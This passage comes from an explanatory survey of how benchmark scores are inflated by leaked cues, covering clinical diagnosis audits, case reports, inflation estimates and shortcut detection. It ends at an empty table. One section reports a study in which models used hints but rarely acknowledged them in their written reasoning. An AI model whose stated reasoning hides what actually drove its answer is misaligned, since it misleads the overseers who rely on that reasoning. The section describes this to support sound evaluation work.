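A residual rate of zero also does not show that every cue is gone, because the maximal mask removes the same kinds of text that the checker detects. A phrase such as "in front of the pawn" can remain and narrow down the move. Parfenova treats the mask as a cautious control and warns that it may also delete legitimate reasons.

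Filler text can also lower a model's performance. In a related test, Qwen2.5-32B ranked every legal move in 50 positions. It placed the puzzle's correct move in its top three 42% of the time when given only the position, but 26% of the time when Parfenova added a brief, plausible explanation from a different puzzle. An auditor who replaces a cue with text from another item may therefore measure the harm done by the replacement.

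### Planting a cue on purpose

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have caught a planted cue. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, ran this kind of positive control with a simulated robot arm that was learning to copy an expert. They didn't use a language model, but the same method applies to language models.

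The robot received an early signal showing which slot an object belonged in, then had to remember the slot while it waited. The researchers added a leak by shifting the object's reported height slightly up or down during the wait, depending on the slot, so that the robot could read the answer from its sensors instead of remembering it. They tested five leak sizes and a no-leak condition, with 16 training runs for each.

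| Size of the leak | None | 0.5 mm | 1 mm | 2 mm | 4 mm | 8 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot accuracy | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Runs that chose the slot correctly | 5 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| Flagged by the planned detector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flagged by a later detector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 4 |

Accuracy rose with the size of the leak, from 0.68 to 0.98, so the robot was using it. The smallest leak had no effect, probably because the sensor's 2 mm noise masked it. The detector the researchers chose before the experiment flagged only one of 96 runs. It looked for robots that chose the right slot while storing very little in memory. The reasoning was sensible, but a robot that reads the slot from its sensors can still fill its memory with other things.

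Li and colleagues then devised a better detector, which checked whether the memory held the information about the slot. It flagged none of 166 correct runs from ordinary training on clean data. It caught 11 of 15 correct runs with a 2 mm leak, but only 4 of 16 with the largest leak, where accuracy was highest. They also designed it after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data before anyone relies on it. Without the planted leak, they would have had no reason to doubt the original detector, and 95 unflagged runs would have looked like a clean result.

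An auditor of a text benchmark can do much the same with the calendar items. In a copy of the set, the auditor adds a sentence such as "She has not made clear which meeting she means" to some of the items where asking is correct, then gives the copy to a colleague who doesn't know which items have changed. Repeating this with the sentence in 10%, 30% and 60% of those items shows how common a cue has to be for the audit to detect it. Some of the added sentences should be paraphrases.

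### Why the model's stated reasoning is not enough

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it takes much less work than removing the cue and testing again, and it can suggest which cues to test. But it can't reliably show whether a model used a cue, because models often use a hint without mentioning it.

In 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, repeated and extended an experiment by Chen and colleagues on thirty models. The researchers took multiple-choice questions and added a hint pointing to an option that the model hadn't chosen without the hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer (A), and another was code that appeared to come from the grader. When a model switched to the hinted option, a second model read its reasoning and judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint and relied on it. The researchers corrected the score for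 switches that would have happened by chance.

All thirty models acknowledged correct hints less often than incorrect ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. An action cue amounts to a correct hint, so auditors who rely on reading the reasoning are most likely to miss the hints that inflate benchmark scores. One likely reason is that a model pointed towards the right answer can usually find a sound argument for it, which then looks like the whole explanation.

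Two more benign explanations account for some of the gap. A model might mention a correct hint but solve the problem on its own, which wouldn't count as relying on the hint. When Redwood Research counted any mention of the hint, the median gap fell to about 21 points. A model might also have got the question right on a second try without help. Leaving out questions that a model answered correctly at least once in five further attempts reduced the median gap to 19 points. Every model still showed a gap in both checks.

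The newest GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints at some of the highest rates in the study and rarely mentioned those hints. For these and several other recent models, the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning, which might have left out mentions of the hints. The results for correct hints also come from few questions, between 14 and 63 from MMLU for most models, because a correct hint can change the answer only if the model was wrong without it.

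The count of acknowledged hints also depends on which model grades the reasoning. On the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts, Claude 3 Opus found far fewer acknowledged hints than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and Redwood Research couldn't say which was right. The researchers didn't need either grader to tell whether DeepSeek-R1 had switched its answer, because they had run each question with and without the hint.

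## A full audit of clinical diagnosis benchmarks

Deleting a sentence is a good test when the cue is confined to that sentence. In medical diagnosis benchmarks, the suspected cue can run through the whole description of the patient, because someone wrote it after learning the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues looked for this problem in the records of 27,489 emergency admissions to one American hospital. In their audit, HindAudit, they first suspected a different part of these benchmarks, found almost nothing there, and then turned to the case descriptions.

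### How hindsight gets into a case

Nobody can re-examine a patient who went home years ago, so benchmark builders work from old records. They usually start with the discharge summary, which a doctor writes when the patient leaves hospital. By then the doctor knows the diagnosis, and that affects what goes in. If a man turned out to have a blocked bowel, the summary will probably mention that he had stopped passing gas, and it may leave out his sore knee. The nurse who met him at the door might have written only "abdominal pain". (Court decisions have a similar weakness when judges set out the facts after reaching a verdict.)

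A language model then often rewrites the summary as a description of a patient who has just arrived. The instructions for DiagGym, a simulated clinic for training and testing diagnostic agents, tell the model to leave out test results, treatments and anything that implies a diagnosis. A model can follow these instructions perfectly and still keep the sentence about gas, because that symptom did come before the visit. It also can't restore the sore knee, because the summary doesn't mention it.

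Next, the agent being tested orders examinations. If it orders one that the real patient never had, another model simulates a plausible result. Builders usually give this simulator the full record, including the final diagnosis.

Zhu and colleagues separated three channels through which hindsight could reach the agent:

- the line that tells the simulator the final diagnosis
- the rest of the patient's history in the simulator's input, which also comes from the discharge summary
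- the case text that the agent itself reads

Benchmark builders had mostly worried about simulators revealing the diagnosis and case texts naming it, so they told simulators not to reveal it and filtered out those texts.

### The simulator gave almost nothing away

The audit began with a concern the builders themselves had. The researchers registered each planned test by writing its hypothesis, measure and pass mark into a time-stamped protocol before running it. They kept the protocol themselves and designed each test after seeing the previous result, so the protocol records what they decided and when, rather than a single plan fixed in advance.

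They trained a classifier, which they called a judge, to guess the diagnosis from real laboratory results, choosing among 50 groups of diagnoses. If a simulator leaks the diagnosis, its invented results should point to it more strongly when the simulator has been given the diagnosis than when it hasn't. Across five simulators, including the diagnosis line raised judge accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Simulated results also revealed less about the diagnosis than real ones in every set-up.

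To measure how much less, the researchers calculated a retention score:

retention = (p_sim − 1/50) / (p_real − 1/50)

Here p_sim and p_real are the average probabilities that a judge assigns to the correct diagnosis from simulated and real results, and 1/50 is the probability expected by chance. A score of 1 means that the simulated results are as informative as real ones. When each result was generated from the patient's file alone, general-purpose models prompted to act as simulators scored between 0.16 and 0.32. DiagGym's simulator, which was trained on hospital records, scored 0.72. A more flexible judge gave the prompted models higher scores, between 0.43 and 0.62, but still ranked DiagGym's simulator above them.

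The same judges detected a faint leak through the second channel, so insensitivity doesn't explain this null result. The average probability of the correct diagnosis rose by 0.014 to 0.059 when simulators received the discharge history and the diagnosis instead of only the patient's sex and main complaint. The diagnosis line made no measurable difference by itself, so the rise must come mostly from the history. Deliberately planting a leak would have tested the judges' sensitivity more directly.

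The null result also covers only laboratory values. Zhu and colleagues didn't test X-ray reports written by a simulator, which can hint at the answer in far more ways than laboratory values can.

Their test of whether the simulator changes an agent's score was inconclusive. An agent built on a 14-billion-parameter model got 20.7% of diagnoses right with real laboratory results, 19.3% with simulated ones and 19.6% with none. The agent was hardly using the results, so it couldn't have benefited from a leak in them.

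A larger agent did use them in eight groups of diseases that doctors usually diagnose from blood and urine tests. Its accuracy there was 4 points higher when the simulator had the full record than when it had only the patient's sex and complaint. One possible reason is that the simulator made patients look more typical of their disease. When a patient had a normal value on a test that is usually abnormal in their disease, the simulator reported the abnormal value 61% of the time with the full record and 39% without it. The researchers chose these eight groups after the main test and had only 175 cases, so the finding needs to be confirmed. It suggests that simulated results can be less informative overall and still help an agent that looks for one or two decisive values.

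### A planned test that missed a 13-point difference

One of the registered tests concerned the case text. Zhu and colleagues had a model write summaries following DiagGym's instructions, then applied DiagGym's filter, which checks whether the text directly contains the diagnosis. The filter rejected 34.6% of the summaries. They trained one text classifier on summaries and another on the patient's main complaint, and tested both on the 1,760 cases that had passed.

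They had chosen to compare the average probability that each classifier gave to the correct diagnosis. By that measure, the summaries were no more revealing than a complaint of a few words:

| Text | Correct diagnoses | Probability given to the correct diagnosis | Same, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | 35.7% | 0.190 | 0.221 |
| Summary | 49.1% | 0.192 | 0.352 |

The 13.4-point gain in the first column does not appear in the second. The two classifiers differed in confidence. The one given summaries assigned its top diagnosis an average probability of only 0.25 and spread the rest over the other 49 groups, although its top diagnosis was right about half the time. The one given complaints was also underconfident, but much less so.

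Recalibration scales a classifier's confidence to match how often it is right on other patients. After recalibration, the difference appeared in the probabilities too. The researchers still reported the registered test as failed, because its rule specified the raw probabilities. They advise other auditors to compare classifiers by accuracy or by a proper scoring rule, a measure on which a classifier scores best by outputting its true probabilities.

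### The same patients, described at arrival

Zhu and colleagues ran the main comparison after six registered tests had failed. They built an arrival record for each patient from what the emergency department noted at triage (the main complaint, vital signs, pain score and urgency), plus sex, allergies, past illnesses and family history. They then gave four language models one version of each case at a time and asked which of the 50 groups of diagnoses was most likely. The comparison used 1,053 cases that had both a triage record and a summary that passed the filter.

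Because the result was exploratory, they registered a repeat before running the models on 1,091 other patients. The table gives the average accuracy of the four models:

| What the models read | 1,053 original cases | Same cases, diagnosis words deleted | 1,091 other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% | 23.5% |
| Arrival record | 25.4% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% | 36.2% |
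| Discharge history | 45.3% | 41.7% | 43.1% |

On the original cases, models scored 14.2 points higher with the summary than with the arrival record, and 19.8 points higher with the discharge history than with the arrival record. To pass, the repeat on new patients had to show both gaps at 5 points or more and too large to be explained by chance. The gaps were 11.1 and 18.1 points (all gaps are calculated from unrounded scores). This was the only registered test in the audit that passed. The new patients came from the same hospital and selection process, so the repeat rules out a fluke in the first sample but doesn't show that the gaps would appear with other hospitals' records.

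The four models were Phi-4 and three sizes of Qwen2.5, all small and old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers ran everything on their own server to protect the records, so they couldn't test the leading commercial models. A fifth model, from the Llama family, had slightly larger gaps than the other four. Nobody knows how large the gaps would be for a much stronger model, which might make better use of either the arrival record or the hints.

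A summary is also easier to read than a list of measurements, which could have helped the models even without leakage. To check this, the researchers used a control much like a placebo edit. They had the arrival record rewritten as a narrative, using the same model and instructions that had produced the summaries. This raised accuracy by 1.5 points and left gaps of 13.2 and 18.8. The rewritten records were still shorter and less detailed than the summaries, so the control accounts for style but not for the amount of information.

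The wording of the prompt mattered more. With a different prompt, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's gap fell from 14.9 points to 10.0 for summaries and from 20.7 to 7.1 for discharge histories. Both gaps kept the same direction, but a figure such as "14 points" applies only to the prompt that produced it.

### Why deleting the diagnosis's name doesn't help

Deleting diagnosis words lowered all the scores by 3 to 5 points, including those for the arrival record, and the gaps stayed at 14.8 and 20.3 points.

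The researchers then deleted other kinds of words from the summaries, retraining the text classifier each time. Removing words about treatment, examinations, the hospital stay or the patient's history changed its accuracy by less than a point. Removing all of these and the diagnosis words together left its accuracy at 49.9%, still 14 points above that of the classifier that read only the complaint.

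The words it relied on most were largely symptoms, synonyms and abbreviations. "Melena", the medical word for black stools, pointed to bleeding in the gut, "flatus" to a blocked bowel, and "calf" to a blood clot in the leg. Zhu and colleagues describe an invented patient whose arrival record lists weakness, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. Her summary adds daily ibuprofen and two days of black, tarry stools. A medical student could make the diagnosis from that summary, but a filter looking for "gastrointestinal hemorrhage" would not flag it.

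Filters that look for the diagnosis by name are still common. *VeriDx* (2026), a system that makes diagnoses in stages, uses a model to check whether the opening description directly states the confirmed diagnosis, and cuts the phrase if it does. This is worth doing because a stated diagnosis makes an item useless, but a set that has passed such a check can still contain most of the extra information that HindAudit measured.

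*CLExEval* (2026) goes further. Clinicians ranked the clues in 40 cases by how strongly they supported the diagnosis, then produced five versions of each case. One was complete, one lacked only the diagnosis's name, and the other three lacked progressively more of the strongest clues. Comparing a model's results across the versions shows how much it depends on those clues, but not whether they came from hindsight. A strong clue may be something the patient said on arrival, and removing it makes the case harder for a doctor too.

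How the name is removed also matters. When Zhu and colleagues replaced diagnosis words with a placeholder, the text classifier got better at guessing the diagnosis:

| Treatment of diagnosis words | Accuracy from summaries | Accuracy from discharge histories |
|---|---|---|
| Left in | 0.491 | 0.559 |
| Deleted | 0.495 | 0.558 |
| Replaced with a placeholder | 0.525 | 0.574 |

This is probably because placeholders show how often, and where, the author named the disease. Doctors may mention a patient's known kidney disease in every other line and a surprise finding only once, so a text full of placeholders suggests the known kidney disease. Deleting the words outright avoids adding this new cue, though it can leave some odd sentences.

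The placeholders had little effect on language models that hadn't been trained on the task. For the smallest Qwen model, the gap between summaries and arrival records was 14.4 points with placeholders and 14.8 with deletion. So the mistake is mainly a risk for audits that use trained classifiers to look for leaks, and perhaps for models trained on the benchmark's own items.

### Why the gap is an upper bound

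The 14-point difference in these scores can't be attributed to hindsight alone, because the arrival record also lacks information that an emergency doctor would get by asking questions before making a diagnosis. The invented patient with the tarry stools, for example, would probably have mentioned them within a minute or two. The hospital database has no notes that emergency doctors wrote at the time, so the arrival record contains no history of the present illness. It also omits the patient's medication list and social history.

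Part of the gap is therefore information that depends on knowing the diagnosis, such as an author's choice of which symptoms to mention. The rest is ordinary history-taking missing from the arrival record. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the gap an upper bound on hindsight, and the true figure could be anywhere below it.

The bound isn't perfectly tight, because the arrival record may contain a little hindsight. Its list of past illnesses comes from the discharge summary, and 32% of the arrival records contain a diagnosis word, though some of these words refer to chronic conditions that were already known. Any hindsight would make the gap too small, but the effect must be small, since models scored only 0.2 points higher with the arrival record than with sex and main complaint alone.

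The results for individual diseases fit both explanations. Summaries helped most with diagnoses that doctors usually confirm by a scan or a procedure, adding 48 points for intestinal obstruction, 45 for abdominal hernia and 34 for strokes caused by a blocked artery. They didn't help with headache, unexplained chest pain or nausea and vomiting. Hindsight would produce this pattern, because an author who knows the scan result can write the summary to fit it. But a good bedside history would also help distinguish a blocked bowel from other causes of stomach pain, and it would add little when the diagnosis, such as headache, is just the symptom the patient reports. Each disease had only 10 to 31 cases, so the individual figures are rough.

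To measure how much of the gap comes from hindsight, an auditor would need admission notes that doctors wrote before they knew the diagnosis. Until such notes are available, the researchers recommend at least reporting an arrival-record score next to a benchmark's main score.

### What the case text did to agents' scores

Real diagnostic benchmarks let the model order tests, which might make up for a thin description. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran six agents on the same 1,053 cases. Each agent could request up to eight examinations, including blood tests, the first scan and the physical examination, and received the patient's real results.

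| Agent's model | Arrival record | Summary | Discharge history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 44.6% | 48.7% |
| Phi-4 | 35.6% | 40.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.0% | 41.2% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.9% | 38.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 33.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.5% | 29.4% | 36.1% |

On average, agents scored 7.2 points higher from the summary than from the arrival record, and 12.5 points higher from the discharge history. The order of the agents hardly changed. Of the 15 pairs among the six agents, only Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-32B swapped places between the arrival record and the summary. That gives a Kendall's tau of (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87, where 1 means identical rankings.

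The general rise in scores changed the order of only two agents, so such a benchmark can still help in choosing between models, but 44.6% is not a reliable estimate of accuracy in an emergency department. The agents ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters, so most of their scores were far enough apart for the order to survive the rise. The two that swapped places had similar scores, as do the rival models that developers usually want to compare.

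The two experiments also suggest that the summaries make testing less useful. The four models from the main comparison ran both without tests and as agents that could order them. Given the arrival record, they averaged 25.4% without tests and about 31% as agents. Given the summary, they averaged 39.7% without tests and about 38% as agents. This comparison is loose because the prompts differed. Still, a case text that leaves little for tests to add is a serious problem for a benchmark meant to measure whether an agent orders the right ones.

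### Rare diseases and published case reports

HindAudit covered 50 common groups of diagnoses. For rare diseases, benchmark builders often rely on published case reports, whose authors knew the diagnosis before writing. *Auditing evaluation artifacts and data leakage* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis by Jian Yang and colleagues, is the most closely related work that Zhu and colleagues cite for their case-text result. Zhu and colleagues say it showed that language models infer rare diagnoses from treatments mentioned in the narrative.

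Treatments fail the timing half of the decision-time test, as the antibiotics in Epic's sepsis model do. If a report mentions that a baby started a low-phenylalanine diet, the diagnosis is almost certainly phenylketonuria, and the doctor who ordered the diet already knew that. HindAudit's finding that treatment words made almost no difference doesn't contradict this, because its summaries came from a model told to leave treatments out, and many emergency treatments, such as fluids and painkillers, suit dozens of conditions.

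Ning, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MMRareBench*, took more precautions than most builders of rare-disease benchmarks. They turned case reports into 1,756 questions with medical images, removed titles, abstracts and conclusions, and replaced the diagnosis and its known aliases with a placeholder. Automated checks, including one for answers left in the text, then rejected about 30% of the candidate questions. For the task of suggesting the next examination, they also cut the narrative off at a point in time. They don't describe a similar cut for the diagnosis task, so its narratives could still mention treatments. An auditor could check by searching them for drug names and procedures.

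A case report can also leak the answer when nothing in the question's wording reveals it. Some diagnostic programs compare a patient's symptoms with disease profiles in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a public reference work, and rank the diseases by how well they match. HPO's curators build these profiles partly from published case reports. If a benchmark takes a patient from one of those reports, the program compares the patient's symptoms with a profile that already includes them.

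In *Observed, Curated, Reused*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured the effect with 991 patients from 154 publications. They used old releases of HPO to find when it first cited each patient's report, and kept the patient's symptoms the same throughout. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, the average of patient scores that are 1 if the program lists the right disease first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on.

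| Version of HPO | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Last release before it cited the patient's report | 0.26 |
| First release that cited the report | 0.84 |
| Same release, with every entry citing the report removed | 0.05 |

HPO's general growth doesn't explain the jump. In a control comparison, scores rose by 0.582 when HPO added the patient's report, but by only 0.002 for publications from the same period that HPO didn't newly cite.

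The drop to 0.05 overstates the problem, though. The removal deleted every entry that cited the report, even if other publications supported the same symptom, so the correct disease lost some evidence it would have had anyway, while rival diseases kept everything they had gained since the earlier release. When Ahmed and colleagues repeated the analysis and removed only the entries that cited no other publication, the report's effect fell from 0.79 to 0.37, which is still very large.

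This leak is a borderline case under the definition of an action cue, because the giveaway is in the program's reference material rather than in the item, much as when a search agent finds the answer online. It still fails the timing test, since no doctor can consult a report about a patient who hasn't been diagnosed yet. Ahmed and colleagues accept up-to-date reference material when the aim is to show how useful a program would be today. Even then, evaluators should remove the patient's own report, because a new patient won't have one.

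## Estimating how much the score was inflated

The clinical audit could only put an upper bound on hindsight. An auditor who can edit the items can do better. Let *p* be the share of items that contain the cue, *A* the model's accuracy on those items as released, and *A′* its accuracy on the same items after the auditor has removed the cue. Then:

inflation = p × (A − A′)

Suppose a set has 500 calendar items like Priya's, and 150 of them contain a sentence that reveals the correct action. A model gets 92% of those 150 right and 61% of the other 350. The auditor deletes the sentences, has people confirm that the gold actions are still correct, and runs the model again. This time it gets 66% of the 150 right.

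| Version of the set | 150 items with the cue | Other 350 items | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 92% | 61% | 70.3% |
| Cue removed | 66% | 61% | 62.5% |
| Cued items dropped | none left | 61% | 61.0% |

Here *p* is 0.3, so inflation is 0.3 × (92 − 66), or 7.8 points, which is also the difference between 70.3% and 62.5%.

Dropping the 150 items requires no editing and no further model runs, but it puts the inflation at 9.3 points, which is 1.5 too high. Those items were slightly easier than the rest even without the cue (66% against 61%), and a five-point difference on 30% of the set comes to 1.5 points. If the cued items in another set were harder than the rest, dropping them would make the estimate too low.

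Counting every leaked success as a failure, as in the SWE-bench figures, is even harsher, because the model might have solved some of those items without the leak.

How much leakage inflates a score depends on both the model and the benchmark. A model that is good at comparing calendar entries might get 97% of the 150 items right with or without the giveaway, so its score would not be inflated. An auditor therefore can't measure inflation on one model and subtract it from another model's score.

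The formula also works only for measures that are averages over items, such as accuracy. F1 isn't one, so an auditor who uses F1 has to score the whole set in both versions and subtract one score from the other.

### How certain the figure is

The auditor ran each of the 150 items in two versions, so the uncertainty depends on how many answers changed. Say 45 items went from right to wrong and 6 went from wrong to right. The net loss is 39 items out of 150, or 26 points. With *b* = 45, *c* = 6 and *n* = 150, the standard error is:

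√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(51 − 39²/150) / 150 ≈ 0.043

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives a fall of about 18 to 34 points on the cued items. Multiplying by 0.3 gives inflation of 5.3 to 10.3 points.

McNemar's test, which *C2-Faith* (2026) explains for newcomers, checks whether a fall like this could be chance. It leaves out the 99 answers that stayed the same and uses only the 51 that changed, which split 45 to 6. A fair coin flipped 51 times would split at least that unevenly about once in 55 million tries.

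The interval is too narrow if the items aren't independent. If the 150 items came from 30 templates, a model that has trouble with one template will probably get several items wrong. The usual remedy is a bootstrap over whole groups. The auditor draws 30 templates at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the fall in score. After repeating this a few thousand times, the auditor takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of models writing code for data analysis, resamples its 304 queries this way because each query appears under many conditions.

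The placebo measures how much accuracy falls from editing alone. Suppose that deleting a harmless sentence from the same 150 items lowers accuracy from 92% to 90%. Subtracting those 2 points from the earlier fall leaves 24 points, so inflation is 0.3 × 24, or 7.2 points.

Comparing the placebo version of each item directly with the version that lacks the cue is simpler than adjusting the old interval. Shifting that interval down by two points would be wrong, because the placebo effect is itself uncertain. If 43 items are right in the placebo version and wrong without the cue, and 7 are the reverse, accuracy falls by 24 points, with an interval of about 16 to 32. Inflation is then between 4.7 and 9.7 points.

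This estimate does not account for cues that the auditor missed. If readers checked 60 of the other 350 items and found no leak, up to 5% of the 350 could still contain one. That is about 18 items, and if leakage raised the score on each by 26 points, they would add another 0.9 points of inflation to the overall score.

### The gap between leaky and clean items

Many audits compare scores on the leaky and clean subsets without editing the items. In the calendar example, the gap between the subsets is 31 points, of which 26 come from the cue and 5 from the leaky items being easier. Separating the two effects requires scores on the edited versions.

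*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) made both kinds of comparison using cases from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Watson and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a claim would win, lose or end some other way, based on a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts. A language model had written the summaries from the published judgments, with instructions to leave out the outcome.

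Two legal experts read the 1,128 test claims and marked any whose text revealed the outcome. At least one of them marked 289 claims (25.6%). All but one of the standard classifiers did substantially better on these claims than on the rest. The exception looked only at single words, and it scored 0.01 lower on the marked claims. Watson and colleagues think it missed the wording that revealed the outcome because most of that wording consists of phrases, such as "was unfairly dismissed".

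They then tried removing the leak from their best classifier, which used three-word phrases. A language model picked out 200 phrases that seemed to reveal an outcome, such as "claimant failed to", from the classifier's vocabulary of 5,000. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Version of the classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
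| Trained and tested on all phrases | 62.27 |
| Trained on all phrases, with the 200 masked in the test | 60.85 |
| Retrained and tested without the 200 | 61.62 |
| Trained on the 200 alone | 56.07 |

In the bottom row, a classifier given 4% of the phrases gets 90% of the full score and beats the legal experts, who scored about 51 from the same summaries. But removing those phrases lowers the score by only 1.4 points. Both results can be true because the summaries contain overlapping clues, so a classifier that loses one clue can often use another. Training a model on the cue alone shows how well it could score using that cue, but provides very little evidence of how much the cue inflated the full score.

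The 1.4-point fall is the closest measure of inflation here, since it compares the same trained classifier with and without the phrases. The 0.65-point fall after retraining instead reflects how well someone could predict outcomes if they cleaned the data first. That is useful to people building legal tools, but not to an auditor testing a finished language model that won't be retrained.

I would not conclude from this that hindsight adds only 1.4 points to legal prediction.

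The list of phrases is rough. When two reviewers independently judged a sample of 30, they agreed on 73%, and the language model that made the list agreed with one of them, a law professor, on only 53%. One listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is close to the ordinary name for a type of claim, so a worker might well use it before any hearing. Other giveaways surely remain in the text. Watson and colleagues give no confidence intervals for either fall.

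If the items can't be edited, an auditor can still compare leaky and clean items of similar difficulty. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on training contamination, proposes measuring each item's difficulty by the share of a panel of older models that gets it right, then resampling the two groups until their difficulties match. This makes sense for contamination, because models that predate a benchmark can't have memorised it. It works badly for action cues, because older models can use the cue too. They would get more of the leaky items right, making those items seem easier than they are, and matching on that difficulty would hide part of the inflation.

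### Totals that hide large changes

In the calendar example, the cue always points to the gold action. When a cue sometimes points to a wrong action, removing it raises the score on some items and lowers it on others, so the total may barely change.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, asked the model Qwen3-14B whether 2,554 published claims were true, without showing it any evidence. They then asked again with names and dates replaced by placeholders. One claim became "[GPE_1] has developed a new vaccine to fight [PERSON_1]". (The original was about Russia and COVID-19, which the software had taken for a person.)

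| Measure | Original claims | Names masked | Always answering "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 | 0.679 |
| Share of true claims it got right | 0.421 | 0.131 | 0 |
| Share of false claims it got right | 0.846 | 0.937 | 1 |

The drop in accuracy of only 0.032 (top row) understates how much the names mattered. The model got about 240 fewer true claims right and about 160 more false ones, mostly because it answered "false" more often, which is correct for 68% of the claims.

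The names help only a model that learned in training how the story turned out, so they aren't strictly action cues. Masking them also makes a claim harder for anyone to judge. To separate the effect of memory from that of lost information, Lu and Setiawan repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text predates 97.5% of the claims. Its score on true claims rose from 0.394 to 0.686 when they masked the names, so masking doesn't push every model towards "false". But even on the original claims, GPT-2-XL was less accurate than always answering "false", so its scores are poor evidence of how much information the masking removed.

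The same paper has an example of forgetting to multiply by *p*. Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B written evidence, either from everything the benchmark supplied or only from pages they could date to before the claim. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher with the unrestricted evidence. For 54% of the claims they found no earlier page, so the restricted version had no evidence, and the gap was 9.0 points. For the other 46% the gap was 3.1 points. They describe 3.1 of the 6.3 points as hindsight, but that gap applies to only 46% of the claims, so it contributes 0.46 × 3.1, or 1.4 points, to the total. The remaining 4.9 points combine the effects of hindsight and of having no evidence in the restricted version.

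Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues (2026), in *The Neighbour's Label*, deliberately created a leak to study how gains and losses cancel. Models had to predict what a speaker would do next in a conversation, such as ask a question or make an offer. They saw four labelled examples, which a program chose for their similarity to the test item. When the program could choose from the same conversation, it usually picked the turn just before the test item, with its label. Copying that label gives the right answer only when the speaker does the same kind of thing again.

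The effect on the total is a weighted sum of the two:

total change = s × (change on repeats) + (1 − s) × (change on switches)

Here *s* is the share of turns that repeat the previous act. It was 13.5% in SGD, a set of conversations with a booking assistant, and 23.2% in AMI, a set of recorded meetings. Because repeats are rare in SGD, a loss of about 3 points on turns that switch acts would cancel a 20-point gain on repeats.

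In both small language models tested, the leak raised the probability given to the correct act on repeats and lowered it on switches. This held in all eight combinations of model, dataset and sample, although 4 of the 16 estimates could be due to chance. In one AMI sample, the leak raised the share of switches for which Qwen2.5-7B wrongly predicted the previous act from 10.2% to 33.6%. Yet that model's total accuracy on AMI rose by only 3.6 points. Mistral-7B's total accuracy on SGD fell by 3.8 points, so a check for suspiciously high scores would not have detected the leak there.

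Amini and colleagues also ran a placebo test with a simple text classifier. Training it on an earlier turn that came from the same conversation but shared no text with the test item had no detectable effect on repeats. So the gain came from the neighbouring turn rather than from training on the same conversation in general. They didn't re-test any published system, and the official versions of their datasets don't have this leak.

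For the calendar set, the remedy is to report the change in score separately for each gold action, and separately for items where the cue points to the right action and items where it points to a wrong one. If deleting a phrase lowers the score by 20 points on "ask" items and raises it by 8 on "cancel" items, readers should see both numbers.

### Items with shortcuts aren't always easier

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and found that models often don't score higher on items with a shortcut.

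Their tool builds on the options-only test. Three strong models try to answer each item without seeing the question, then guess what the question was. Another model compares each guess with the real question. If a model picked the right option but guessed a different question, the tool counts that as a shortcut, and it flags the item if at least two of the three models took one. The comparison is meant to avoid flagging items that a model solved by working out the question. On TruthfulQA, models solved 83% of the items from the options alone, but the tool flagged only 6%.

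The researchers then gave ten models the complete items. Averaged over the twelve benchmarks, accuracy was 73% on flagged items and 77% on the others. When they pooled all the items, so that larger benchmarks counted for more, both figures were 77%. The direction of the difference varied by benchmark. On TruthfulQA, the models scored 60% on flagged items and 78% on the rest, though only about 25 items were flagged. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, they scored 53% on flagged items and 47% on the rest.

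How the tool selects items probably explains much of this. When Balepur and colleagues counted every item that models could solve from the options, regardless of what question they guessed, accuracy was 84.5% on those items and 69.0% on the others. A model that can reconstruct an item's question usually knows the subject well, so leaving out the items with reconstructed questions removes many of the easy ones.

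Some flagged items may not have a shortcut. A model that picks the right option by luck will usually guess the wrong question, and the tool flags items with that pattern. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options, models solved 22% of items from the options alone, close to the 20% expected from guessing, and the tool flagged 20%. A question that is hard to reconstruct may also be vague or badly worded, in which case models would struggle with it even when they can read it.

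These results are a good reason not to assume that a high options-only score means a badly inflated benchmark. But they don't show that inflation is zero or negative, because nobody removed the shortcuts and tested again. Suppose a model scores 55% on 150 flagged items and 61% on the other 350. If it would score 45% on the flagged items without the shortcut, the shortcut adds 3 percentage points to its overall score, even though it scores lower on the flagged items than on the rest.

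### Telling the model not to take shortcuts

Editing can't fix some items. A maths problem with a short numerical answer may be open to trial and error however the author words it. An evaluator can leave such items alone and tell the model to solve them properly.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, did this with hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They wrote instructions that discouraged guessing, searching for an answer and checking it afterwards, and similar methods. A model that couldn't find a rigorous solution was allowed to say so. A panel of other models then judged whether each solution had used a shortcut. These are the averages for three leading models of early 2026:

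| Measure | Ordinary prompt | Instruction against shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
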